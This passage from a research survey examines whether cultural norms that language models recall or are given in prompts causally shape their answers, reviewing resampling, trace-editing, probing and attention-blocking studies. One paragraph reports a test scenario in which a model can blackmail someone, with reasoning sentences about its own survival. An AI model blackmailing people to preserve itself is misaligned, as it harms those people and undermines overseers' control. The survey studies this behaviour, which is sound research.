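Cutting a trace before a norm also removes everything after it, so the cut can't isolate that norm's effect. *CRoS* (2026) notes that an answer may also change after a cut simply because the model has less information. The norm's position in the trace matters too. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that once a model has settled on an answer, the remaining steps have little or no influence on it, even when the model appears to challenge or recheck it. Some of the later remarks about haircuts in Qwen3-32B's English trace could be such steps.

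Cutting traces short can still help locate the point where a model settles on an answer. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studies how models interpret "some" and "or". It cuts each trace at a series of lengths and compares the probabilities of two possible answers after each cut. The same method could track the probabilities of "swimming" and "haircut" through a trace, including shifts too small to change the final choice.

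Inserted errors often have less effect on newer models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning traces of nine open models in seven ways, including by inserting a false mathematical fact, and had the model continue eight times from each altered trace. The models nearly always recovered, but less reliably when they were smaller or when the change came early. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", were important for recovery. Irrelevant text and errors could make the traces more than three times as long.

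Recovery would probably be harder with norms, because a model can discover a false mathematical statement by redoing the calculation but can check a norm only against what it remembers. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had originally solved, which also favours recovery. Still, if an experimenter reverses a norm, lets the model keep reasoning and sees little change, the model may have corrected the norm rather than ignored the trace.

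### Resampling from one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of single sentences using only text the model generated. They had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just after a given sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they kept only the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. The text before the sentence is identical in both groups, so this comes close to the fair comparison that the definition requires.

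The method can find influences that early answering misses. In one problem, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first heads for the wrong answer, 20, but in the thirteenth sentence it decides to convert the number to decimal first. This decision greatly raises the chance that it will reach the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal this effect, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

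Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used a simpler measure when they studied how a model decides whether to interview a job candidate. They took the chance of a "yes" after a sentence and subtracted the chance just before it. Unlike a general measure of how much the answers change, this shows the direction of the effect. But it understates the effect of anything the model was likely to write anyway. If the model states a norm with probability q at that point, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a correct answer with and without the norm, then

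p₁ − [q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀] = (1 − q)(p₁ − p₀).

If the model states the swimming taboo in 80% of continuations and the taboo raises accuracy by 30 points, the before-and-after difference is only 6 points. Keeping only the continuations without the norm, as Bogdan and colleagues' filter tries to do, avoids this underestimate.

Models also tend to restate content that an experimenter has removed from their reasoning. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the content stayed out of the whole trace, and counted the attempts. In a test scenario where a model can blackmail someone, sentences about the model's own survival were easy to remove and had almost no effect on the decision, although a reader might have taken them for the motive. A recalled norm could likewise seem to explain an answer while having almost no influence on it.

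Handwritten insertions are a poor substitute for resampling. In the same scenarios, sentences that the researchers wrote themselves or copied from other traces had effects close to zero, while sentences with the same intended meaning that the model produced in context had much larger effects. The model often ignored or quickly overrode inserted text that didn't fit.

It isn't clear how much recalled facts matter compared with other sentences in the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues found that planning and expressions of uncertainty had more effect than recalled facts, but they studied only 20 traces on ten maths problems. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) gave models logic problems whose premises contradict real-world facts, and found that recalling facts was among the most influential steps. Questions about customs need much recall and little calculation, so the ranking from maths may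 not apply to them.

### The missing experiment for cultural norms

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have altered the recalled norms in a model's reasoning trace on cultural questions. Ye and colleagues counted recalled norms but did not change them, and *CultureForest* put norms into the prompt. *CulTrace* (2025) follows cultural reasoning through a model's layers and translates what it finds into words, but does not alter the written trace. The closest study is *The Culture Within*, which stopped models from reading a false norm in the prompt while they answered. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of answers that agreed with the documented norm from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt did not contain the false norm. This result may not apply to recalled norms, because a model may treat its own statements differently from a user's.

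The missing experiment needs a model whose trace the experimenter can edit, such as Qwen3. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose questions whose norms the model possesses and which it answers correctly in 25% to 75% of runs, the range Bogdan and colleagues used. Questions that it always gets right or wrong leave little room for an effect.
2. Collect traces and mark the recalled norms without using the gold answer. Remove any sentence that states the model's choice or draws a conclusion from a norm, since "so it must be swimming" would give away the norm's content after the norm itself had gone.
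3. Prepare five versions of the text before the answer: no trace, filler, the trace with its recalled norms, the same trace with a neutral sentence in place of each norm, and the same trace with each norm reversed. All versions except the first should have the same length.
4. Make the model answer at once from each version. Then repeat the experiment and let it continue reasoning, recording how often it restates or corrects a norm.

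The table gives invented results for three hypothetical models that must answer immediately. All three score 60% without a reasoning trace and 75% with their recalled norms, so comparing scores with reasoning on and off could not distinguish them.

| Text before the answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Filler | 63% | 72% | 63% |
| Trace with recalled norms | 75% | 75% | 75% |
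| Norms removed | 66% | 74% | 74% |
| Norms reversed | 48% | 73% | 50% |

The causal effect of the norms is the third row minus the fourth, which is 9 points for model A. Of the other 6 points of its gain, 3 come from extra computation and 3 from the rest of the trace, which might include a closer reading of the question.

For model B, the effect is 1 point, and filler alone produces 12 of the 15 points. Reversing the norms also makes little difference, so the model's answers seem to depend only slightly on them.

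Model C also gains only 1 point from the norms in its reasoning, but it loses 25 points when the experimenter reverses them. It doesn't need the true norms written out, perhaps because it recalls them without stating them, but it follows false ones. An experimenter who tested only the reversal would wrongly conclude that stating the norms had made this model's answers correct.

An average over all norms could hide effects in opposite directions, so the experimenter should report results separately for norms that support the gold answer and norms that support another option, and for true and false norms. Questions like those in *CultureForest* would be a better test than the Ghost Festival question. In the latter, the swimming taboo reveals the answer, so a large effect would show only that the model uses its own reasoning trace.

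Edited sentences may also have little effect on a model's answer if they don't fit the rest of its reasoning. To avoid editing the version without norms, the experimenter could resample from the point where the norm appears and keep a continuation that doesn't contain it. This works less well for reversed norms, because a model will rarely write the opposite of a norm it has learned. The experiment is therefore likely to underestimate the effect of reversing a norm.

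The standard error depends more on the number of questions than on the number of runs. If the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points and accuracy is around 70%, 400 questions with 20 runs of each version would give a standard error of about 1.4 points and require 40,000 answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which inserted hints into models' traces, used 50 queries with 100 runs per condition. Under the same assumptions, that design would give a standard error of about 3.7 points. The 400-question design could easily detect model A's 9-point effect, but a 2-point effect would still be uncertain.

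A smaller version could start with the Ghost Festival trace in which Qwen3-32B chose the haircut. Replacing the four remarks about haircuts with neutral sentences, while keeping the one about swimming, would test whether the misplaced taboo caused the mistake. Replacing all four at once is important because each could make up for the loss of another. If the model then chose swimming much more often, the haircut norm at least partly caused the mistake. If it still chose the haircut, the preference probably came from something else, such as the question itself or the rest of the trace.

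## Supplying a true or a false norm

An experimenter can easily write a norm into the prompt and choose whether it is true, whereas editing a recalled norm inside a reasoning trace is difficult. The model then reads the norm instead of recalling it, so the results apply to recall only indirectly. However, they cover thousands of norms, and the false norms show whether a model checks a norm before following it.

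### Supplying only true norms

*NormAd* was an early experiment of this kind. It has 2,633 short stories, and the model must judge whether a character's behaviour is acceptable by answering yes, no or neutral. The stories don't name a country. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The experimenter adds one of three kinds of information:

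- the country, in this case Egypt
- the country and a general value, such as appreciation of the host's effort
- the norm itself, which is that guests should leave a little food to signify abundance

The correct answer is no. When given only the country, the best models scored 51% to 56%, where guessing would give about 33%. Giving them the general value raised this to between 59% and 63%. When given the norm itself, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.6% and Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 81.8%. Two graduate students scored 95.6% on a sample. GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because versions of it had written and filtered the stories.

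These models are now old, but they gained at least 25 points when given the norm. *CultureForest* also put true norms into the prompt, and both results suggest that models can apply many norms they don't know or fail to retrieve. The old models did worst on gift-giving, where the norms specify details such as the number and colour of the gifts.

Neutral stories were also difficult for the models. Even with the norm supplied, five of the strongest averaged 42%, compared with 98% for the students. In one of these stories, the norm is about complimenting the food, but the character shares lunch with a friend who has turned up unexpectedly. The norm doesn't apply, so the gold answer is neutral. A model that answered yes may have misapplied the norm, or it may have rated sharing lunch as acceptable without using the norm.

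*NormAd* supplies no false norms, so a model could do well by relying on whatever the prompt contains. Testing whether models check a norm requires a version of the prompt with a false norm.

### Adding a contradictory norm

*The Culture Within* did this with CultureLens, a benchmark of 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, extracted individual norms from the Cultural Atlas. For each norm, it wrote a scenario that doesn't name the country, a sentence stating the norm, a sentence stating its opposite, and two possible responses.

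In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. A separate sentence places the scene in Indonesia. The true norm is that people don't open gifts as soon as they receive them, and the contradictory norm is that they do. The two options are to set the gift aside for later, which is correct, or to open it right away.

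The researchers tested each scenario with up to eight combinations of information. Some combinations included a general value, such as the importance of not offending others, but only 3,495 scenarios had one. In the two-option format, the models chose between the two responses, and in the open format they wrote their own advice. Two other language models judged whether the advice aligned with the documented norm, without seeing which information the prompt had contained. Human annotators agreed with each judge on about 86% of the labels, and most disagreements arose because the judge was stricter.

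The table shows the results for three open models. In each cell, the first number is the percentage correct in the two-option format and the second is the percentage of open answers that were aligned.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| Value | 81.6 / 64.3 | 94.1 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 75.1 |
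| True norm | 85.6 / 76.0 | 97.8 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 82.4 |
| Country and value | 85.4 / 75.9 | 93.5 / 77.8 | 95.5 / 88.8 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
| True norm, country and value | 94.7 / 93.2 | 98.9 / 91.8 | 99.5 / 98.1 |
| Country and contradictory norm | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

In the open format, supplying a true norm along with the country raised alignment by 21 to 34 points. Supplying a contradictory norm lowered it by 32 to 47 points, to below the level with no information.

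The two-option results with a contradictory norm are harder to interpret because the instructions in that format were to write brief reasoning before choosing and to use any cultural context provided. A model that followed the false norm was therefore partly obeying the instructions. The open format had no such instruction, so its results are better evidence that models follow false norms by default.

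### How much the truth of a norm matters

True and contradictory norms start from different positions, because a true norm often agrees with what the model would have answered anyway. *The Culture Within* therefore also looked only at cases where the supplied norm opposed the answer that the model gave without it. With the country named, the models changed their answer to fit the norm in the following percentages of cases:

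| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True norm | 85.4 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Contradictory norm | 74.2 | 77.4 | 48.9 |

Whether the norm was true made a difference of only 8 to 11 points for Llama and Gemma. Qwen distinguished true norms from false ones much better, although it still gave up a correct answer about half the time.

Naming the country made the models more likely to accept true norms. When told only that people point with their chin, Gemma answered that this was a trick question and that people point with a finger. When the prompt also placed the scene in Samoa, Gemma accepted the norm. Naming the country also made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept false norms. It lowered alignment under a contradictory norm from 28.4% to 17.9% for Llama and from 25.7% to 17.1% for Gemma, but made almost no difference for Qwen. If the models had been checking the norm against what they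 had learned about the country, naming the country should have helped them reject a false one.

However, following a supplied norm isn't always a mistake. A user who writes that people open gifts immediately may be describing one family or setting a condition for the question. Qwen often seems to have interpreted the prompt this way. Of 15 sampled answers that followed a contradictory norm, 12 attributed it to the prompt, and five also mentioned the documented custom. One answer about Egypt noted that the eldest traditionally holds authority in the family, then followed the prompt's different rule.

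Llama more often presented the false norm as fact. Given only the country, it correctly answered that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden. Given the contradictory norm, it described declining as impolite there. In the two-option format, Llama also invented supporting customs in 8 of 12 sampled explanations for wrong choices. For example, it claimed that men in Spain avoid shaking hands with the left hand because people consider it unclean.

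A researcher searching the explanation for recalled norms would count these invented customs, because the prompt didn't contain them. Yet the false norm in the prompt probably caused the choice, and Llama then invented a custom to justify it. A false recalled norm can therefore result from a wrong answer rather than cause it.

### Predicting the answer before it starts

*The Culture Within* then examined what happens inside the models as they write open answers. A model processes text in a series of layers. At each position in the text, it has an internal state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates with information from earlier positions.

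The researchers recorded the model's state at the last position of the prompt, before the model began its answer. They trained a linear probe to predict from this state whether the answer would stay aligned despite the contradictory norm. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen aligned case above a randomly chosen unaligned one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

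The probe scored 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen. A probe that used only the words of the prompt scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the state contains information about how the model has processed those words. The scores hardly changed when the researchers tested only cases that the model answered correctly from the country alone, so the probe was not just detecting whether the model knew the norm.

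A reasoning trace would start from this same position, with the state already favouring one outcome, but the trace might still change that outcome. The probe shows what the model is likely to do when it answers without a trace.

The researchers also looked for signs that the models compare the norm with the country. Let h be the internal state with a given combination of information. They calculated

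I = h(country and norm) − h(country) − h(norm) + h(neither).

The quantity I is zero if naming the country changes the state in the same way with and without the norm. Any other value must come from the country and the norm appearing together. The researchers calculated the average difference in I between true and contradictory norms, then measured how strongly each contradictory case showed that difference.

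This measure predicted aligned answers with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen but only 0.58 for Llama and Gemma. Those two models therefore seem to detect some conflict between the norm and the country, but this detection has little connection with their answers. The measure uses a single direction in each model's state, so it could miss other signs that a model is comparing the norm with the country.

### Blocking and erasing the norm

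A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test what the norm does, the researchers prevented it from reaching the answer.

Attention is the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier positions. The researchers zeroed the attention from the answer to the norm's words. The norm stayed in the prompt, but information from it could no longer reach the answer directly. In a sample of 400 cases, this returned Llama's and Gemma's alignment almost to its level when the prompt contained only the country. Blocking a true norm had the same result.

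Blocking the norm in only a few middle layers produced most of the effect. Layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 accounted for 73% of the full effect, and layers 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48 accounted for 86%. Blocking it in the same number of later layers did almost nothing. Each layer contains many attention heads, which draw on earlier text in different ways. In Llama, blocking eight of the 128 heads in those middle layers worked as well as blocking all 128. In Gemma, blocking the eight most effective heads produced only about a fifth of the effect.

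Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so the researchers also used a method that works on all three models. They erased the norm by replacing the states at its positions with the average state of the scenario text. Erasing it before the middle layers raised alignment by 43 points for Llama, 54 for Gemma and 30 for Qwen. Erasing it after them raised alignment by only about 8 points, because most of the information had already spread to the rest of the text. The models took in true and contradictory norms at the same depth.

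The most informative comparison is between cases that a model answered correctly when given only the country and cases that it didn't. The table shows the percentage of aligned answers in each group when the prompt included a contradictory norm.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct from the country alone** | | | |
| Norm left in place | 25.5 | 17.6 | 53.3 |
| Norm blocked in all layers | 88.9 | 85.7 | – |
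| Norm erased early | 84.7 | 86.0 | 93.4 |
| **Not correct from the country alone** | | | |
| Norm left in place | 7.3 | 7.0 | 27.1 |
| Norm blocked in all layers | 13.9 | 25.8 | – |
| Norm erased early | 27.3 | 30.5 | 22.9 |

*The Culture Within* concludes that the contradictory norm overrides the model's knowledge without removing it. This is right, but the test could hardly have shown otherwise. A sentence in a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can't delete anything the model learned. Blocking the norm also makes the prompt work almost as if it contained only the country. The researchers chose the first group because the models answered correctly when given only the country, so a return to nearly 90% is roughly the expected result.

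The correct answer returned as soon as the norm stopped reaching it. This result is still useful because it rules out the possibility that the norm had changed how the model processed the rest of the prompt so much that the correct answer was no longer available.

Knowledge of the country offers some protection against a false norm. Across the whole benchmark, Llama's answers were aligned in 26% of the cases that it had answered correctly from the country alone, compared with 6.5% of the others. Even so, it abandoned about three in four of its correct answers.

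### A guidebook, a rumour and a doubt

The researchers next changed how they introduced the contradictory norm but kept its wording the same. The table shows the percentage of open answers that were aligned.

| Presentation of the contradictory norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Stated without a source | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
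| Introduced as hearsay | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Given before the country | 38.8 | 43.5 | 80.5 |
| With the user's doubt added | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

How the norms were presented mattered more than which model was used. Qwen resisted false norms much better than Llama when the norms were given without a source, but not when they seemed to come from a guide. A system that retrieves documents for a model would often supply norms in this second, more persuasive form.

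The user's doubt about the false norm probably gave away information, so the high scores in the last row don't necessarily show that doubt made the models consult their knowledge. If a user says that people open gifts immediately but isn't sure this is right, a model can guess that people wait, even if it knows nothing about Indonesia. When Qwen was given only the country, its answers were aligned about 75% of the time, less often than when it was given a false norm followed by doubt.

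Separating these explanations would require adding the same doubt to true norms. A model that used its knowledge would still follow most of them, while a model that reacted only to the doubt would reject many. *The Culture Within* varied the presentation only for contradictory norms, so the table can't show which happened.

### Training models to reject false norms

The researchers also trained the models in two ways. Plain training used prompts that gave only the country, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the correct answers. Mixed training added prompts with values, true norms or contradictory norms, and when the norm was contradictory, the answer corrected it. The table shows the percentage of aligned open answers on new scenarios from the countries used in training.

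| Model | Training | Country alone | With true norm | With contradictory norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 |
| | Plain | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| | Mixed | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | None | 63.9 | 93.5 | 16.8 |
| | Plain | 73.9 | 99.8 | 4.0 |
| | Mixed | 71.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| Qwen | None | 73.7 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| | Plain | 78.2 | 100.0 | 15.3 |
| | Mixed | 76.8 | 90.0 | 92.4 |

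Plain training improved the answers from the country alone but made the models even more likely to follow a false norm. Mixed training largely fixed this, and worked equally well for eight countries left out of training. But it also made the models reject some true norms, so alignment with a true norm was 5 to 7 points lower than in the untrained models and 10 to 13 points lower than after plain training.

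After mixed training, Llama surprisingly gave aligned answers more often with a contradictory norm (85.4%) than with only the country (70.1%), and the other two models showed the same pattern. The false norm seems to have served as a clue, as the user's doubt did, because a model that suspects a norm is false can recommend the opposite.

With the country removed from the prompt, 80.0% of Llama's answers after mixed training were aligned when it was given a true norm, and 80.4% when it was given a contradictory one. Llama can't have checked those norms against a particular country. It may have learned which norms are implausible almost anywhere, or it may have recognised how DeepSeek-V4-Pro words a false norm. The 85% with the country named therefore probably overstates how well Llama checks norms against its knowledge.

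Mixed training also made the models less likely to recommend following a personal request, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. When such a request replaced the contradictory norm, the untrained Llama recommended doing what the person asked in 75% of cases, but after mixed training it did so in only 26%. Gemma and Qwen changed in the same way. Adding examples of genuine requests to Llama's training raised the figure to 100% and lowered alignment with a contradictory norm by only about 3 points.

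### Whether reasoning helps models reject bad claims

A model that reasons before answering could detect that a norm is false. *The Culture Within* doesn't test this by comparing the same model with reasoning on and off. Its two-option format asked for brief reasoning, and models given a contradictory norm still did worse than guessing. This is only weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because the prompt also instructed the models to use the context.

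Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied a similar problem involving statistics. They gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, one source described a sensible method but reported an impossible result. For example, an analyst with data on 2,400 customers gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require a sample in the millions.

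When the models reviewed this claim by itself, they identified the problem at least 95% of the time, but in the chat they mostly failed to act on it. Across three subject areas, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid statistics did.

In the customer example, the five models with readable reasoning traces questioned the impossible statistic in only 12% to 29% of cases, and when they did, they still endorsed the source 48% to 77% of the time. In one trace, Qwen3-32B remarks that the interval seems too precise and might be an error, then assumes it is correct and adopts the analyst's estimate. Pradhan and Goley found the same general failure with reasoning on and off, and conclude that it is present before reasoning begins and that reasoning doesn't correct it.

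Endorsing the source can be reasonable, because an analyst who reports a bad interval may still have the best data. The effect on the final estimate is stronger evidence, because the source had more influence with an impossible interval than it would have had with no statistics.

Explicit warnings helped some models but also reduced reliance on valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate matches the other sources and 1 means it matches that source. A checklist of specific statistical errors lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.22 for GPT-5.4. It also lowered the influence of valid statistics by 0.18 and 0.04, respectively.

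These two models became considerably more sceptical of the impossible statistics than of the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley's description of the overall result as blanket scepticism seems too strong for them. But the checklist named the kinds of errors in advance, which a user could rarely do. It also left three of the six models no more sceptical of impossible statistics, or even less sceptical.

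Cultural norms would probably be harder to check, since a model can't recalculate them. The study therefore gives little reason to expect reasoning alone to protect models from false norms. It doesn't settle the question, because its chat contained several competing sources, while CultureLens has a single norm.

### From supplied norms to recalled ones

A norm that a model writes in its reasoning trace becomes part of the input for the text that follows, so a false recalled norm could steer the answer in the same way as a false supplied one. The models in CultureLens processed true and false norms in the same layers, and nothing suggests that those layers process only text from a user.

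If recalled norms had the same force as supplied ones, recall would have to be fairly accurate to be useful. Let t be the share of recalled norms that are true. Using Llama's open-answer results, the percentage of aligned answers would be

92.6t + 17.6(1 − t).

Recalled norms would raise Llama's score above the 58.2% it achieved from the country alone only if more than 54% of them were true. The threshold is 61% for Gemma and 60% for Qwen. A model whose recalled norms were true only half the time would do better without them.

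This calculation assumes that true and false recalls occur at random, which is unlikely. The experimenters chose which norms to supply, but a model recalls norms from its own knowledge. Suppose Llama recalled a true norm whenever it would have answered correctly without recall, and a false one whenever it would have answered incorrectly. About 58% of its recalled norms would then be true, but recall would change almost none of its answers, because each norm would support the answer Llama would have given without it.

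Recalling a norm can change a model's answer only when the norm conflicts with what the model would otherwise have said. Some open answers in CultureLens suggest that recalling a true norm could help. Gemma advised someone in Hungary to spend a free weekend on thermal baths, museums and walks. It left out seeing family, although the documented norm is that free time revolves around the family. Once the prompt included a relevant value, Gemma put visiting family first, so it had probably already learned the norm but not used it. Of 60 sampled answers that were only partly aligned, 36 also left out the relevant behaviour.

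False recalls also differ from contradictory norms in content. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote each contradictory norm as the direct opposite of a documented one, while a model's own errors tend to follow other patterns. In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were correct answers for other countries. The models' wrong answers tended to come from neighbouring cultures or cultures with more text online, though this tendency was weaker in questions about cultures with little text.

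A recalled norm that is false for one country may therefore be true for another country or another occasion, as with the haircut taboo in the Ghost Festival example. Such a norm is probably harder to recognise as false than one that directly contradicts the true norm. But it may do less damage, because a model that favours a better-documented culture would often have given that culture's answer even without stating the norm.

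A model may also treat its own statements differently from a user's. Models learn in training to take users' messages seriously, which could make a supplied norm influence a model more than one it recalls. But Macar and colleagues found that a model's own sentences influence it much more than inserted ones, which suggests that recalled norms could have a strong influence too.

The strength of a recalled norm's effect is hard to predict because presentation matters so much. Between 5% and 91% of Qwen's answers aligned with the same false norm, depending on how the researchers introduced it. A norm that a model states confidently in its trace might work like one from a guide, while a remark about what "some people" do might work more like hearsay. Position could add to the effect, since supplied norms were more persuasive when they came after the country than before it, and a recalled norm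 comes after the whole prompt.

Researchers could test the comparison by placing true and contradictory versions of the same norm in either the user's message or the model's reasoning trace. Qwen-3.5-27B would suit this test because it distinguishes true from false norms better than the other two models. If a contradictory norm lowered alignment by about 30 points in both places, the results for supplied norms would be a reasonable guide to how much harm false recalls can do. If it had much less effect in the trace, the CultureLens results would mainly show how much models defer to users.

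## Asking the model to state the convention first

A model that knows a norm but fails to recall it might do better if the experimenter told it to state the norm before answering, without supplying the norm. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-3 write statements relevant to a question. Another model then answered the question with each statement in turn, and they kept its most confident answer. On a set of school science questions, this raised accuracy from 48% to 58%, compared with 49% for random sentences and 56% for text that continued the question.

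### Inferring the country and choosing the unit

Miao and colleagues tested the idea with units of measurement. Their CAPRI dataset has 4,992 conversations about 172 pictures, with users from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 3,672 conversations, the user asks for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, and the gold answer is the unit or currency of the user's country. The others, about times of day and quantities such as "some" or "most", have no gold answer.

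Each conversation comes in six versions, ranging from the bare question to one in which the user says where they are from. The versions in between have neutral wording or give one or two hints about the country. In separate tasks, the models had to name the user's country and answer the user's question. A program checked the country in the first task and the unit, but not the number, in the second.

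With no hints, models almost never named the country, and they chose the expected unit roughly 30% to 60% of the time. One hint raised their accuracy on the country to about 80%, but their choice of unit improved much more slowly. With two hints, they almost always named the country correctly but still chose the expected unit less often. The gap narrowed when the user stated the country, except for Llama-3.2-11B, which seemed unable to connect countries with their units.

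Miao and colleagues then tried two kinds of reasoning. In the first, the models used their normal reasoning mode with the same prompt. In the second, the models had to reason about the user's background in the first part of their response, end that part with a sentence naming the country, and give the answer in the second part.

Plain reasoning improved the choice of unit, and the two-part instruction improved it further. In the best reasoning model of each family, accuracy on the unit matched or exceeded accuracy on the country. After one hint, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had almost no gap left and the largest Qwen and Gemma models came close, but the smaller ones still had a considerable gap. With the two-part instruction, 93% of Gemma-4-31B's traces explicitly linked the country to the unit, compared with 3% for Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest model.

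Accuracy on the unit can exceed accuracy on the country because many countries share units. A model that mistakes a French user for a Spanish one will still choose Celsius. A model that always answered in metric units and US dollars would get 74% of the 3,672 conversations right without using any hints. Conversations that involve prices or American users are therefore the most informative. With no hints, models nearly always gave prices in dollars, which is wrong for nine of the ten countries.

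Comparing plain reasoning with no reasoning is also not quite fair for Qwen, because Alibaba trained the two modes as separate models. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between plain reasoning and the two-part instruction.

### What the instruction adds

The two-part instruction could help by getting the model to recall a convention it would otherwise have missed, by having it write the convention down before answering, or by reminding it that culture matters. Miao and colleagues partly controlled for the reminder, since every prompt for the second task already told the model to suit its answer to the user's preferences and cultural background, and models without reasoning still fell short. But the two-part instruction repeats the reminder in a form that is much harder to ignore.

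It is also unclear whether the gain comes from recalling a convention. The first part of the response has to end with the name of a country, not the unit people use there, so the instruction may work mainly by making an implied country explicit. This would fit the results without reasoning, where the gap narrowed when the user named the country.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving every version the same reminder about culture and varying what the model writes, and in what order:

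| Version | Compared with | What the difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then country and usual unit | Answer only | The effect of a stronger reminder |
| Country and usual unit, then answer | Answer, then country and usual unit | The effect of the order |
| Country, then answer | Description of the picture, then answer | The effect of naming the country instead of writing something else |
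| Country and usual unit, then answer | Country, then answer | The effect of recalling the convention |

The most important control compares asking for the convention first with asking for the answer first, because both versions request exactly the same content. This comparison requires reasoning to be turned off. Otherwise the model could work out the country in its trace before answering, and the order of the final response would hardly matter.

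### Why customs are harder than units

Units suit this kind of test because each country has an established standard that a program can recognise, but even units need exceptions. Miao and colleagues left the United Kingdom out of the questions on distance and room size because people there use both metric and imperial units. Some of their human annotators also answered in jō and pyeong, Japanese and Korean measures of room size that were not on the list of accepted units. To apply a custom, a model must also judge whether it holds in the user's region, on that occasion and for that person.

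The questions about times and quantities have no fixed standard, so although the two-part instruction made the models' answers differ more between countries, there is no way to tell whether the differences were right. Some of the changes in answers given without reasoning look arbitrary. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite described a basket of eggs as "some", changed this to "half" for a user called Lucas who mentioned samba, and went back to "some" when the user said they were from Brazil.

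Health advice is harder still. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 fictional users from six cultures. Each user follows some norms of their culture, such as deferring to elders, and avoids others. The models read earlier conversations with a user and then answered health questions, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the advice suited that user. The follow rate is how often the advice accommodated a norm the user follows, and the avoid rate is how often it suited a user who avoids the norm.

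The table compares three prompts: the conversations alone, the conversations with an instruction to identify cultural cues before answering, and a prompt that lists the norms and the user's attitude to each. It leaves out Qwen-3.5-397B, which often produced a long trace but no answer. All numbers are percentages.

| Model | Follow rate: conversations → cues first → norms listed | Avoid rate: conversations → cues first → norms listed |
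|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 → 10.3 → 22.2 | 51.7 → 52.5 → 50.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4.9 → 10.5 → 26.7 | 45.3 → 46.9 → 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4 → 5.1 → 23.7 | 46.0 → 46.4 → 27.7 |
| Llama-90B | 2.6 → 3.8 → 14.5 | 37.9 → 39.0 → 25.5 |

Asking the model to state the cues first raised the follow rate by less than 6 percentage points. The rate stayed below 27% even when the prompt included the norms, so failure to recall them can't be the whole problem.

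The scoring method may partly explain the low scores. GPT-5.2 wrote a list of recommendations for each user and checked how many the advice covered, but good medical advice may not need to cover most of them. Its judgments also matched those of two human annotators on only 64% and 62% of responses. The differences between prompts are therefore more trustworthy than the low scores.

Listing the norms also lowered the avoid rate considerably for three of the four models, even though the prompt said which norms the user avoids. Perhaps mentioning a norm pulls the advice towards it even when the user rejects it. The instruction to find cues first did not have this effect.

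### Deriving norms from a survey

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2026), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, had models write norms about values rather than about units. Their method, Cultural Norm-based Cultural Alignment, uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion and family. They used 261 questions on 13 topics and studied 18 countries. They set aside five questions per topic for deriving norms and tested the models on the rest.

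They compared three ways of deriving the norms:

- **Topic only.** The model receives a country and a topic, and writes norms from what it has learned.
- **Most common answers.** The model also sees the five survey questions with the most common answer to each. It writes one norm per question and then a general norm that summarises them.
- **Ranked answers.** The procedure is the same, but the model sees all the answers to each question in order of popularity.

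The norms then went into the prompt, and the model answered the test questions as a person from that country. The score measures how close its answers are to the most common ones:

S = (1 − √(Σ(aᵢ − rᵢ)²) / D) × 100

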